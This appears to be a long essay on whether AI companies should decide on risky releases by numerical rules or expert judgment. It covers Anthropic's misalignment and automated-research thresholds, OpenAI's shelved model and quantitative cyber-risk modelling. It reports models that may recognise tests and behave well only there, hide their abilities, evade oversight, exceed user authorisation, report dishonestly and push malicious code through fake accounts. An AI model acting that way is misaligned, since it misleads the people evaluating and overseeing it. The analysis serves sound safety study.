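| Kind of misalignment | How likely | Harm | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and nearly everywhere | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
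| Unknown and only in some situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with likelihood | Low |

Anthropic also rates the harm through other pathways and from tampering as low. It rates the overall misalignment risk as "low".

Multiplying ratings like "low" doesn't give a definite result. Two low factors give one in 100 if "low" means one in ten, but one in 10,000 if it means one in 100. Adding ratings is no easier, because several low risks can add up to a moderate one. Two people could therefore accept every entry in the table and still disagree about the total. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February, and it acknowledged in August that the evidence could still plausibly support that rating. The formula structures the assessment, but the overall rating still depends on expert judgment.

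The factors also depend on one another. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight unnoticed. Much of the later argument relies on this claim. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe misalignment and treats that as evidence that there is none, which is reasonable only if it would have noticed the signs.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, if the first claim is true, severe misalignment has a probability of 0.01 and nobody stops it with a probability of 0.1. The product is 0.001. If the claim is false, suppose both probabilities are 0.5, for a product of 0.25. With a 5% chance that the claim is false, the overall probability is:

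(0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.25) ≈ 0.013

That is about 13 times what it would be if the claim were true, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the claim is false. The backup pumps in the hypothetical nuclear plant had the same weakness, because one shared cause could disable both.

Anthropic believes other pathways add little risk mainly because it has looked carefully and found none. This is some evidence, but not proof, and Lewis and colleagues would have recognised the gap.

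The formula is still useful without numbers, because a reader who thinks Anthropic is too optimistic can say which claim is wrong. That is much harder with a plain statement that the risk is low. The wording also shows where Anthropic is least sure. Anthropic says people are "likely" to stop harm from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to stop harm from unknown misalignment that affects nearly everything a model does. In the second case, most of its confidence comes from thinking that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

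METR published a review of this part of the report in October. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's method but agreed that the risk was low. This agreement supports the rating only modestly. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), describe their work as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning better than its facts. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove passages, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

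### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the limits of what a user had authorised and whether it reported honestly what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

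This is the best evidence that test results can stop a commercially important release. It counts against the worry, in its simplest form, that companies will always find a risk acceptable when money is at stake.

It is less clear that a rule made the decision. "The bar" could have been a fixed score, a comparison with the previous model or the opinion of the people in the room. A rule that no model may do worse than its predecessor on any test would be impractical, because if two models are equally safe and their scores differ only by chance, the newer one has a 99.9% chance of doing worse on at least one of ten independent tests. So somebody at OpenAI probably judged that these two results were large and important enough to matter. Neither test clearly fits into the three categories of danger that the company's framework tracks, so its published thresholds probably didn't determine the decision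 either.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. The objection applies equally to rules and to judgment, because a company that can choose its own safety standard can also lower it.

### A speed-up of 1.97

Anthropic's threshold for automated research contains one of the few numbers in these policies, and the company came very close to reaching that threshold in 2026. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products.

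The private version of the report was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

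METR was right about this, because no one can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own estimate, published in November, put the speed-up at about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If Anthropic's 1.97 was about as uncertain, the chance that the true figure was above two was close to 50%. Anthropic's public statement was true of its best estimate, but it made a very uncertain result sound clear. The invented trial of Alder had the same problem when its result was exactly at the cut-off of 1.5.

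METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The two conclusions are compatible because the capability threshold is meant as an early warning, so a company can cross it while the danger is still small.

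METR's figure of two was also partly a judgment, the view of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders couldn't check the judgment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

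The threshold is hard to assess partly because it concerns progress, while staff can more easily be asked about their own productivity. The researcher Ajeya Cotra connects the two with a simple model, in which improvements in algorithms depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour. In Anthropic's example, progress doubles if a year brings an 81-fold increase instead of a ninefold one. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms must supply the other 27-fold, which is three normal years of improvement in one. In Cotra's model, tripling the pace of improvement takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. If staff were twice as productive, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast as usual, and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast.

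In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a range of assumptions to estimate that doubling progress takes four to nine times as much labour at first, and perhaps ten times as much once the easier discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI multiplies their output by about 12, which fits Cotra's estimate. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the estimate is very uncertain and METR had already shown how unreliable such reports can be. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

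Many experts had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial one. This is one of the few questions about AI risk on which expert forecasts have been tested fairly quickly, and these forecasts were too low.

Anthropic's own position changed within days. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on what current models had done. Zinner (2026) points out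 in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic could make the announcement because the threshold covers progress it "expects" as well as progress it has observed. By using expert judgment, it made the announcement earlier than it could have under a purely numerical rule, which would have required it to wait until the measured figure was above two. It might have made the announcement three months earlier still if it had treated 1.97 as two.

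Once the threshold is met, an outside reviewer must examine any risk report from which Anthropic removes important information, but this alone does not oblige the company to stop. If Anthropic is also clearly ahead of its competitors, it promises to delay its work until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Someone at Anthropic will have to judge whether it is ahead and whether the argument is strong.

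### Which decisions followed a number

Some of these decisions are hard to classify, because a company rarely publishes everything that its leaders saw. On the available evidence, they sort roughly as follows:

| Decision | How numbers and judgment interacted |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Numbers overruled judgment |
| Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Judgment filled a gap, towards caution |
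| Anthropic's research risk, February 2026 | Judgment filled a gap, towards reassurance |
| Anthropic's misalignment rating, August 2026 | Judgment filled a gap, towards caution |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Test scores and judgment apparently agreed |
| Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026 | Judgment filled a gap, towards caution |

None of these decisions is a clear case of a company overriding a numerical limit that required it to stop, but this is only slightly reassuring because most of these policies contain no such limit. The list also leaves out decisions that never became public. Companies have good reason to publicise their precautions and little reason to describe a meeting in which staff persuaded themselves to dismiss a worrying result.

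Companies have also changed their rules before the rules could bind them. OpenAI once said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company replaced this rule and said it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to make them safer, and even "critical risk" models if a rival had already released something similar. Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

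Companies have had respectable reasons for such changes. They wrote the early rules when they knew much less about the technology, and Mowshowitz describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defending the new policy as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argued that the new version was clearer about how the company would evaluate models and set stronger requirements for what counts as minimising a risk. But NASA's officials also had reasons each time they relaxed the limit on cracked turbine blades. An override at least leaves a record that the company departed from its rule, whereas rewriting the rule lets the company do the same thing while fully complying with it.

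### Tests that stop giving answers

Two changes in the models have made it harder to leave these decisions to a rule. The first is that many tests have become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish between them. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability were saturated. According to ai.rud.is, the company stood by its "low" rating for research risk with noticeably less conviction than before.

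Saturation is a particular problem for the way companies use tests. Suppose a company reasons that a model can't replace its researchers if it fails at least half of 40 short research tasks. While models solve only five or ten, the company can settle the question with little effort. Once a model solves 38, the company can no longer use this rule to conclude that the model can't replace its researchers. But the score doesn't prove that it can, because researchers also work on projects that last for months. The company can write harder tasks, but that takes time, and the next model may solve those too within a few months. Until the harder tasks are ready, the company has to rely on staff surveys, trends and argument, which is roughly what Anthropic did in 2026.

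Models also increasingly identify situations as possible tests. A model that behaves well only in those situations will pass a safety test that it should fail.

Bayes's theorem, which de Dombal's program used to diagnose abdominal pain, shows how much weaker the evidence from a safety test can become when a model recognises the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A well-behaved model always passes a certain test, and a misaligned one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance of misalignment falls to about 2%. But if a misaligned model usually recognises the test, and so passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. Interpreting a pass therefore requires an estimate of how often a misaligned model recognises the test, which the score doesn't provide.

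Experts who study the same model behaviour closely can disagree about what explains it. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed over whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' greater awareness of being evaluated. Counting bad actions would have shown progress under either explanation. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

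Judgment has an advantage here because people can consider why a model passed. In the Alder example, only the committee could take account of the remarks about taking a test. But experts rely on largely the same tests and transcripts that a rule would use, so if a model's behavior in the tests is misleading, they may be misled too.

The problem will get harder if AI also helps to produce the evidence. Anthropic anticipates in its policy that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments and be able to manipulate the results. It says these assessments should then meet very high standards of evidence. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

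## Quantitative AI risk models and the dispute over their value

Anthropic set out its August 2026 assessment of misalignment risk as a multiplication, but described the factors in words such as "low". The research organisation SaferAI has been trying to do similar calculations with numbers. Murray and colleagues described the general method in December 2025, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Cybercrime is a sensible place to start because it happens every day, so modellers have at least some data.

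### From a benchmark score to a dollar figure

SaferAI's method has six steps, and the first is to choose which attacks to study. The modellers combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possibilities, then kept those that were realistic, had often happened before and seemed likely to change with AI. They ended up with nine, ranging from hobbyists' phishing emails to espionage by the most capable governments.

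They then divide each scenario into four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attempt does. To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every step, such as getting into a network and then moving from one machine to another.

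Next they estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI, using police reports, security companies' data and past cases. An outside expert reviews the figures. To check that such reviews work, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it gave one reviewer, who objected to all three.

The fourth step is to choose a measure of what an AI model can do. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay outsiders to find them. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can trick people, although several of the scenarios depend on that.

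In the fifth step, experts link the benchmarks to the factors. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group would be to break into a certain kind of network if it had full access to an AI model that could solve every benchmark task up to a given one. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, a range and their confidence that the truth lay within it. They then discussed their answers online with the help of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and privately gave a second set of estimates.

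For one scenario, each expert had to make and explain 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so the human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

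Finally, a simulation combines the estimates by drawing many sets of values, each from the ranges of a single expert. Averaging the experts' estimates at each step instead can change the result. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert gives each step a probability of 0.8 while another gives each 0.2. Averaging step by step gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or a 12.5% chance that the attack succeeds. But the first expert's estimates imply a 51% chance and the second's imply 1%, which average to 26%, about twice as high.

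### A worked example

An invented ransomware scenario shows how the method uses these estimates. Fifty groups each make four attempts a year. An attempt has three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so it succeeds 6% of the time. A success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is:

50 × 4 × 0.06 × $2 million = $24 million a year

Now suppose experts think a new AI model would raise the probability of each step by 0.1. The chance of success becomes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the expected damage doubles to $48 million.

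| Input | Without AI | With AI | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 50 | Patchy crime data and judgment |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 4 | Patchy crime data and judgment |
| Getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 | A little data without AI, judgment with it |
| Reaching the important machines | 0.4 | 0.5 | A little data without AI, judgment with it |
| Locking the files | 0.3 | 0.4 | A little data without AI, judgment with it |
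| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million | Reported losses and judgment |

Even the figures that stay the same depend on the judgment that AI will not attract new groups or help them demand more money. The modellers can measure the AI model's benchmark score precisely, but they do not include it in the multiplication. The experts use it only to decide what kind of AI model to imagine.

Data on attacks made without AI are also thin. Criminals rarely publish their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Small errors compound when the inputs are multiplied, so if all six are 20% too high, the result is about three times the correct value (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the result will typically be off by a factor of about 1.6.

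### What the nine risk models produced

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by hobbyists. Their estimates were significantly higher still for an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI did not consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more, and none of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario.

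In the other two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts explained that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the fall also came partly from the way the method turns a range into an average. For quantities such as damage, it uses:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

In an invented example, the best guess for the damage from an attack without AI is $1 million, with a range of $0.1 million to $20 million, so the average is about $4 million. A simulated expert thinks AI makes attacks worse and raises the best guess to $1.2 million, but gives a narrower range of $0.5 million to $3 million. The average then falls by about two thirds, to about $1.4 million, even though the expert thought the risk had gone up. The team found that its simulated experts often gave ranges that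 were too narrow in this way.

The ransomware scenario for small businesses is the only one in which the team could compare human and simulated experts. Their estimates of probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figures for how much AI increases the total risk were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same is true of the other eight scenarios, the published estimates for them are far too low.

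The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the latter. Another gave the same answer however difficult the benchmark task was. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they respect their colleagues' opinions. Some clearly did and others hardly did, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8.

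The risk models also assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't adapt, which probably makes the estimates too high, but they don't model rare, enormous attacks separately, which probably makes the estimates too low. Murray and colleagues recommend that nobody use the exact numbers to make decisions yet, so an AI company that declines to base a release on them is following the modellers' advice.

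### Networks and bands

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) focus more on setting limits than on estimating total damage. They reviewed AI companies' thresholds for cyberattacks and found that many rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little evidence connecting them to harm. They propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability for each effect given its causes. SaferAI also uses these networks, but mainly to follow the steps of a single attack. Jackson and colleagues want to cover the wider situation, including defences, and try out the idea on phishing.

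A small invented network shows how this could work. There is a 30% chance that a new AI model can run convincing phishing campaigns by itself. If it can, there is a 40% chance that losses from phishing will double within a year, and if it can't, a 10% chance. The overall chance is:

(0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 19%

A new test then raises the 30% to 80%, which brings the overall chance to 34%. A company with a limit of 25% would have to act. If better email filters cut the 40% to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 18%, and the company could go ahead. The company can update its estimate after every test and see whether a safeguard is good enough. But someone still has to supply the 40% and the 10%, and no benchmark measures either.

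These networks also become unwieldy as causes are added. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, while one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't include loops, so it can't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that precise probabilities make sense for unprecedented events. An engineer can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's parts, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into such parts. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to choose a probability range, such as one in 1,000 to one in 100, and to record their evidence and assumptions. Assessors also work through a list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and points of access, so that they don't consider only widely discussed dangers.

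They suggest multiplying three probabilities: that the AI system has a dangerous capability, that someone misuses the capability if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. If these range from 0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1, and 0.001 to 0.01 respectively, the overall probability is between one in a million and one in 1,000. A range this wide may reflect real uncertainty, but it can't show whether a risk is below one in 100,000. Readers can at least multiply numerical ranges, which they can't do with a label like Anthropic's "low".

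### Asking for the total instead

All of these proposals rely on experts, which raises the question of whether the steps between the experts' judgments and the final risk estimate are useful. In an online discussion with SaferAI's modellers, one critic argued that the modellers would get a more accurate answer by describing an AI model to the experts in detail and asking how much damage they expected it to do in a year.

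The critic argued mainly that a risk model can omit a factor that changes the whole answer. For example, if attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, while victims who lose more money will spend more on defence. Governments may intervene, and defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Experts can consider all of this when they estimate the total, even if they could not write it as an equation.

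The invented ransomware scenario shows how large these effects could be. With AI, the expected damage was $48 million. If the higher success rate attracts another 25 groups, it rises to $72 million. If businesses instead improve their backups enough to return the probability of the last step to 0.3, it falls to $36 million. The reactions of attackers and defenders can matter as much as the AI model's direct effect, and SaferAI's risk models leave them out.

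Murray and colleagues had already conceded part of this point, writing that a detailed risk model will inevitably miss possibilities that an expert might have allowed for in a single, broader estimate. They try to limit this problem by leaving a step whole when splitting it would add more error than it removed.

The modellers replied to the critic that their experts found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. The critic thought agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total risk, the critic argued, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and the modellers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the equation themselves. The modellers answered that experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and that asking a narrow question gets them all to consider the same one.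 Both are probably right, since experts' totals can differ for either reason.

The modellers' better argument is that a total doesn't show where the risk comes from. Suppose two experts both expect the AI model to raise the damage from $24 million to $48 million. One thinks it will double the number of groups, and the other thinks it will double their success rate. Anyone who asked only for the total would think they agreed. But the first expert should want the company to keep beginners from misusing the model, while the second should want businesses to strengthen their networks.

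The modellers also cited older research as evidence that narrower questions produce better estimates. A textbook on the subject refers to three works published between 1988 and 1996. The modellers accepted that these works are old and may not apply to their kind of risk model. They also said it was unclear whether the improvement would remain once the answers to the narrow questions were multiplied together. They have not yet compared the two approaches on AI risk, so this research offers only modest support.

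A fair comparison would have to use the same quantity for both. The critic suggested asking for the median, the figure that damage is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, while SaferAI mainly reports the expected value. If there is a 90% chance of $10 million in damage and a 10% chance of $1 billion, the median is $10 million and the expected value is $109 million. If an expert gave the first figure and a risk model produced the second, the two would be consistent.

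The two sides are closer than they first seem. The critic supported asking experts to explain their estimates, with rough calculations if they liked, so that others could check the reasoning. The modellers would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to find out where their risk models are unrealistic. They are working on a more qualitative approach to the danger that AI systems escape human control.

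### Does Meehl's result carry over?

Research that followed Meehl's appears to support the modellers. In Einhorn's study, pathologists noticed useful details in biopsies but combined them badly. SaferAI also relies on experts for the details, but combines them by computer. Automating the calculation also prevents omissions like that of one of the nine experts, who apparently forgot a baseline figure.

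However, researchers learned that Meehl's formulas worked by counting outcomes, and there have been no AI catastrophes to count. Recht listed several conditions for rules to outperform expert judgment, and the hardest to meet for AI catastrophes is that success is judged by an average over many cases.

A formula can beat experts even when it is fitted to their own judgments instead of to outcomes, as Goldberg showed with clinicians. Goldberg's formulas copied how each clinician usually reached an overall conclusion. But the experts consulted for SaferAI's risk models never give an overall conclusion, and the modellers decide how to combine their answers. The resulting equation can therefore contain a mistake that none of the experts would have made, such as leaving out the criminals whom higher profits attract.

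To apply Goldberg's idea more directly, researchers could describe 100 imaginary AI models to an expert, with different test results and safeguards, and ask the expert to estimate the total risk of each. They could then fit a formula to the estimates. The formula would remove the expert's inconsistency without requiring data from actual catastrophes, but nobody knows whether experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk are accurate enough to be worth copying.

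The finding that exact weights hardly matter doesn't apply well here either. Dawes's formulas added up several cues, so a mistake in one had a limited effect. In a model that multiplies its factors, assuming 100 groups when there are really 50 doubles the estimate, even if the other figures are accurate.

But a mistake like this cancels out when a company only compares two versions of an AI model, just as a shared error can cancel out in a comparison of two reactor designs. Meehl's result therefore supports using risk models to rank AI models or safeguards more than it supports using them to decide whether a risk is below a fixed limit.

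### The record of unaided judgment

These weaknesses don't show that an AI company's committee would do better. The committee has no record of predicting AI catastrophes either, and Kahneman and Klein would not expect its members to have developed reliable intuition without feedback. Prominent forecasts on a related question, how much AI would speed up AI research in 2026, were too low.

Experts on AI safety also disagree a great deal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then checked how often researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair. The researchers agreed 53% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements with a partner and Baig and colleagues kept only the high-confidence judgments. It reached 77% on the 92 pairs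 in the final test, where the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

Agreement puts a limit on accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher is right with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if they are both right or both wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the researchers make mistakes independently, an agreement rate of 53% means that each is right about 62% of the time, and 68% means about 80%. If they share some of the same mistakes, they are right less often. Judging a research proposal differs from judging whether an AI model is safe, but the result suggests that a company's answer could depend heavily on whom it asks.

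The same study gives some hope for structured discussion. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's choices with those of people in a different discussion pair, so partners persuading each other can't alone explain the higher agreement. Some of the original disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, which a short conversation can fix. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from discussion rather than from dropping the less confident judgments.

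### Testing the experts

A company can also find out which experts deserve more trust. *Expert Elicitation* describes a method for this called the classical model, which is associated with the mathematician Roger Cooke. The organisers ask experts the questions that nobody can answer yet, along with questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organisers already know. Experts who do well on the known questions get more weight in the final estimate.

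For example, suppose three experts answer ten such questions, giving for each a range they are 90% sure contains the right answer. The first expert's ranges contain nine of the answers. The second's contain four, and a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 6,000 tries. The third's contain all ten, but only because they are too wide to be useful. The method rewards experts for being both accurate and informative, so the first would get the most weight.

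Weighting experts by their past performance seems to work quite well. In 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015, it did better than equal weighting in all but one. That comparison favors performance weighting, however, because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Researchers can seldom check the forecasts a study was meant to produce, so for a tougher test they set the weights using some of the questions with known answers and check them against the rest. Performance weights help most with describing uncertainty, while a plain average of the experts often does well for a single best guess.

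SaferAI gave its nine experts some simple calibration exercises but weighted their judgments equally. It could have tested them on recent ransomware payments or the results of an unpublished AI evaluation, and given more weight to those who did best. A committee could do the same before it votes on a release. These tests wouldn't show for certain who is best at predicting a catastrophe, because someone who knows a lot about ransomware may know nothing useful about how an AI model might escape. But they would show a company which of its experts were badly overconfident about their own field.

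Generalist forecasters are another option. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk. Some participants pointed out that superforecasters can compete with specialists on certain questions, but they were less sure that this would hold for technical ones, such as how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasters, does not yet cover such questions.

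Simulated experts are much cheaper than either, and SaferAI tested whether theirs gave sensible estimates. They could tell hard benchmark tasks from easy ones, and their estimates moved in the right direction when attackers became more skilled or defences stronger. These tests show that the answers are coherent but don't establish that they are correct. Five simulated experts played by a single AI model may also share its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five people. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the AI models estimating the risk are the same kind as those being assessed. A future AI model might have an incentive to understate the risk.

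### Checking a risk model without a catastrophe

Jackson and colleagues write that nobody can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with real outcomes, but the model's purpose is to prevent those outcomes. Workshop participants did not solve this problem, but they suggested several partial checks.

A company can test a risk model by changing its inputs and seeing whether the answer changes. If doubling the assumed number of attackers hardly affects which safeguard looks best, the company needn't worry much about getting that number right. But a model that passes this test can still be wrong, because changing its inputs won't reveal factors it leaves out.

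Several teams could also build separate risk models, as climate scientists do. If one team estimates annual damage at $20 million and another at $200 million, but both rank the same safeguard first, a company has better reason to choose that safeguard. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if both teams had asked the same few experts or used the same benchmarks. For example, Murray and colleagues note that if evaluators fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the AI model deliberately hides them, every risk estimate based on those tests will be too low.

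The most convincing way to check a risk model is to predict something that people can observe soon. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people carry out attacks. One of their models also predicts that, once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware groups will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's files. They think the increase would be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't come, the researchers will have good reason to review the model.

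A correct prediction would be harder to interpret. AI models, criminals' methods and companies' defences all change at the same time, so ransomware might increase for other reasons. Attackers who don't use AI at all are also becoming difficult to find, and without them for comparison, nobody can measure how much difference AI makes.

The absence of a certain kind of biological weapons attack provides a little evidence about how likely it is. If no such attack has happened in 30 years, its yearly probability was probably below about one in ten (95% confidence). That limit is far too high to be reassuring, and attackers had no useful AI for most of those years.

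Even a well-tested risk model covers only the scenarios its creators chose. Workshop participants thought many current models therefore give a lower bound on the risk. A company can use a lower bound to show that a release is too dangerous, but not that it is safe, because the missing scenarios can only add to the risk. If the company's limit is $40 million a year and the modeled scenarios add up to $48 million, it should stop. If they add up to $24 million, it still has to judge whether the missing scenarios could account for another $16 million.

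A company could avoid arguing about this in the week before a release. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers can use risk models beforehand to choose their capability thresholds. The company would estimate which test results correspond to $40 million in damage, leave a margin for the missing scenarios and write the resulting threshold into its policy. The threshold would be easy to apply, but the estimates behind it would still be uncertain, and the company would need to repeat the process as attackers and defences changed.

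### Whose estimate people will accept

Jackson and colleagues note that policymakers may be more sceptical of an AI system's forecasts than of a human expert's, even when the AI system forecasts equally well or better. Human experts have a legitimacy that automated systems may lack. If this is right, companies and regulators may keep choosing experts even after a formal method has predicted better in a fair test.

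Expert judgment deserves some of that legitimacy, because a human expert can answer questions, defend an assumption and take responsibility for a mistake. But outsiders can check a published risk model more easily than an expert's judgment. The workshop's participants thought trust would depend on who did the checking, and that an organisation should not audit a risk model after working for its developer.

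Jackson and colleagues suggest combining AI estimates with human oversight. How much this helps will depend on what the humans do. In SaferAI's cyber study, a single expert reviewed all the figures from the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues recognise that reviewers who receive a finished set of estimates may stay too close to them. They suggest having several experts first build their own risk models and then try to agree. This would be a better test but would cost more.

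## Legal duties, commercial pressure and the organisations that deploy AI

An AI company may use a risk model it distrusts if a regulator, an insurer or a court expects it to. It may also avoid a model it trusts, because a rule based on the model could stop a release and cost the company money.

### The value of keeping a choice

Suppose a two-month delay costs Alder's developer $100 million, and the company expects its scoring rule to delay one release in four. Following the rule then costs an average of $25 million per release. A committee can be just as cautious, because it can delay any model, but it can also release one that the rule would have stopped. The rule therefore leaves the company with fewer choices, but it makes the company more credible, because outsiders have more reason to believe a promise that the company can't quietly reconsider the week before a launch.

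A company can reduce the cost of obeying a rule by planning for it. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that the promise was gone from the policy by March 2025, and that none of the other four companies they examined had made a similar promise.

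Competition makes a fixed risk limit harder to keep. A developer can compare its model's risk with the risk at a fixed date, such as 2023, or count only the risk it adds to that from existing models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful company if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Counting only the added risk can produce what it calls "risk creep", so a numerical limit doesn't protect against competitive pressure if the baseline moves. For example, if each new model may raise the risk by 5%, and each developer includes previous models in the baseline, the risk doubles after about 15 models even though every company has stayed within its limit.

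### When a number is written down

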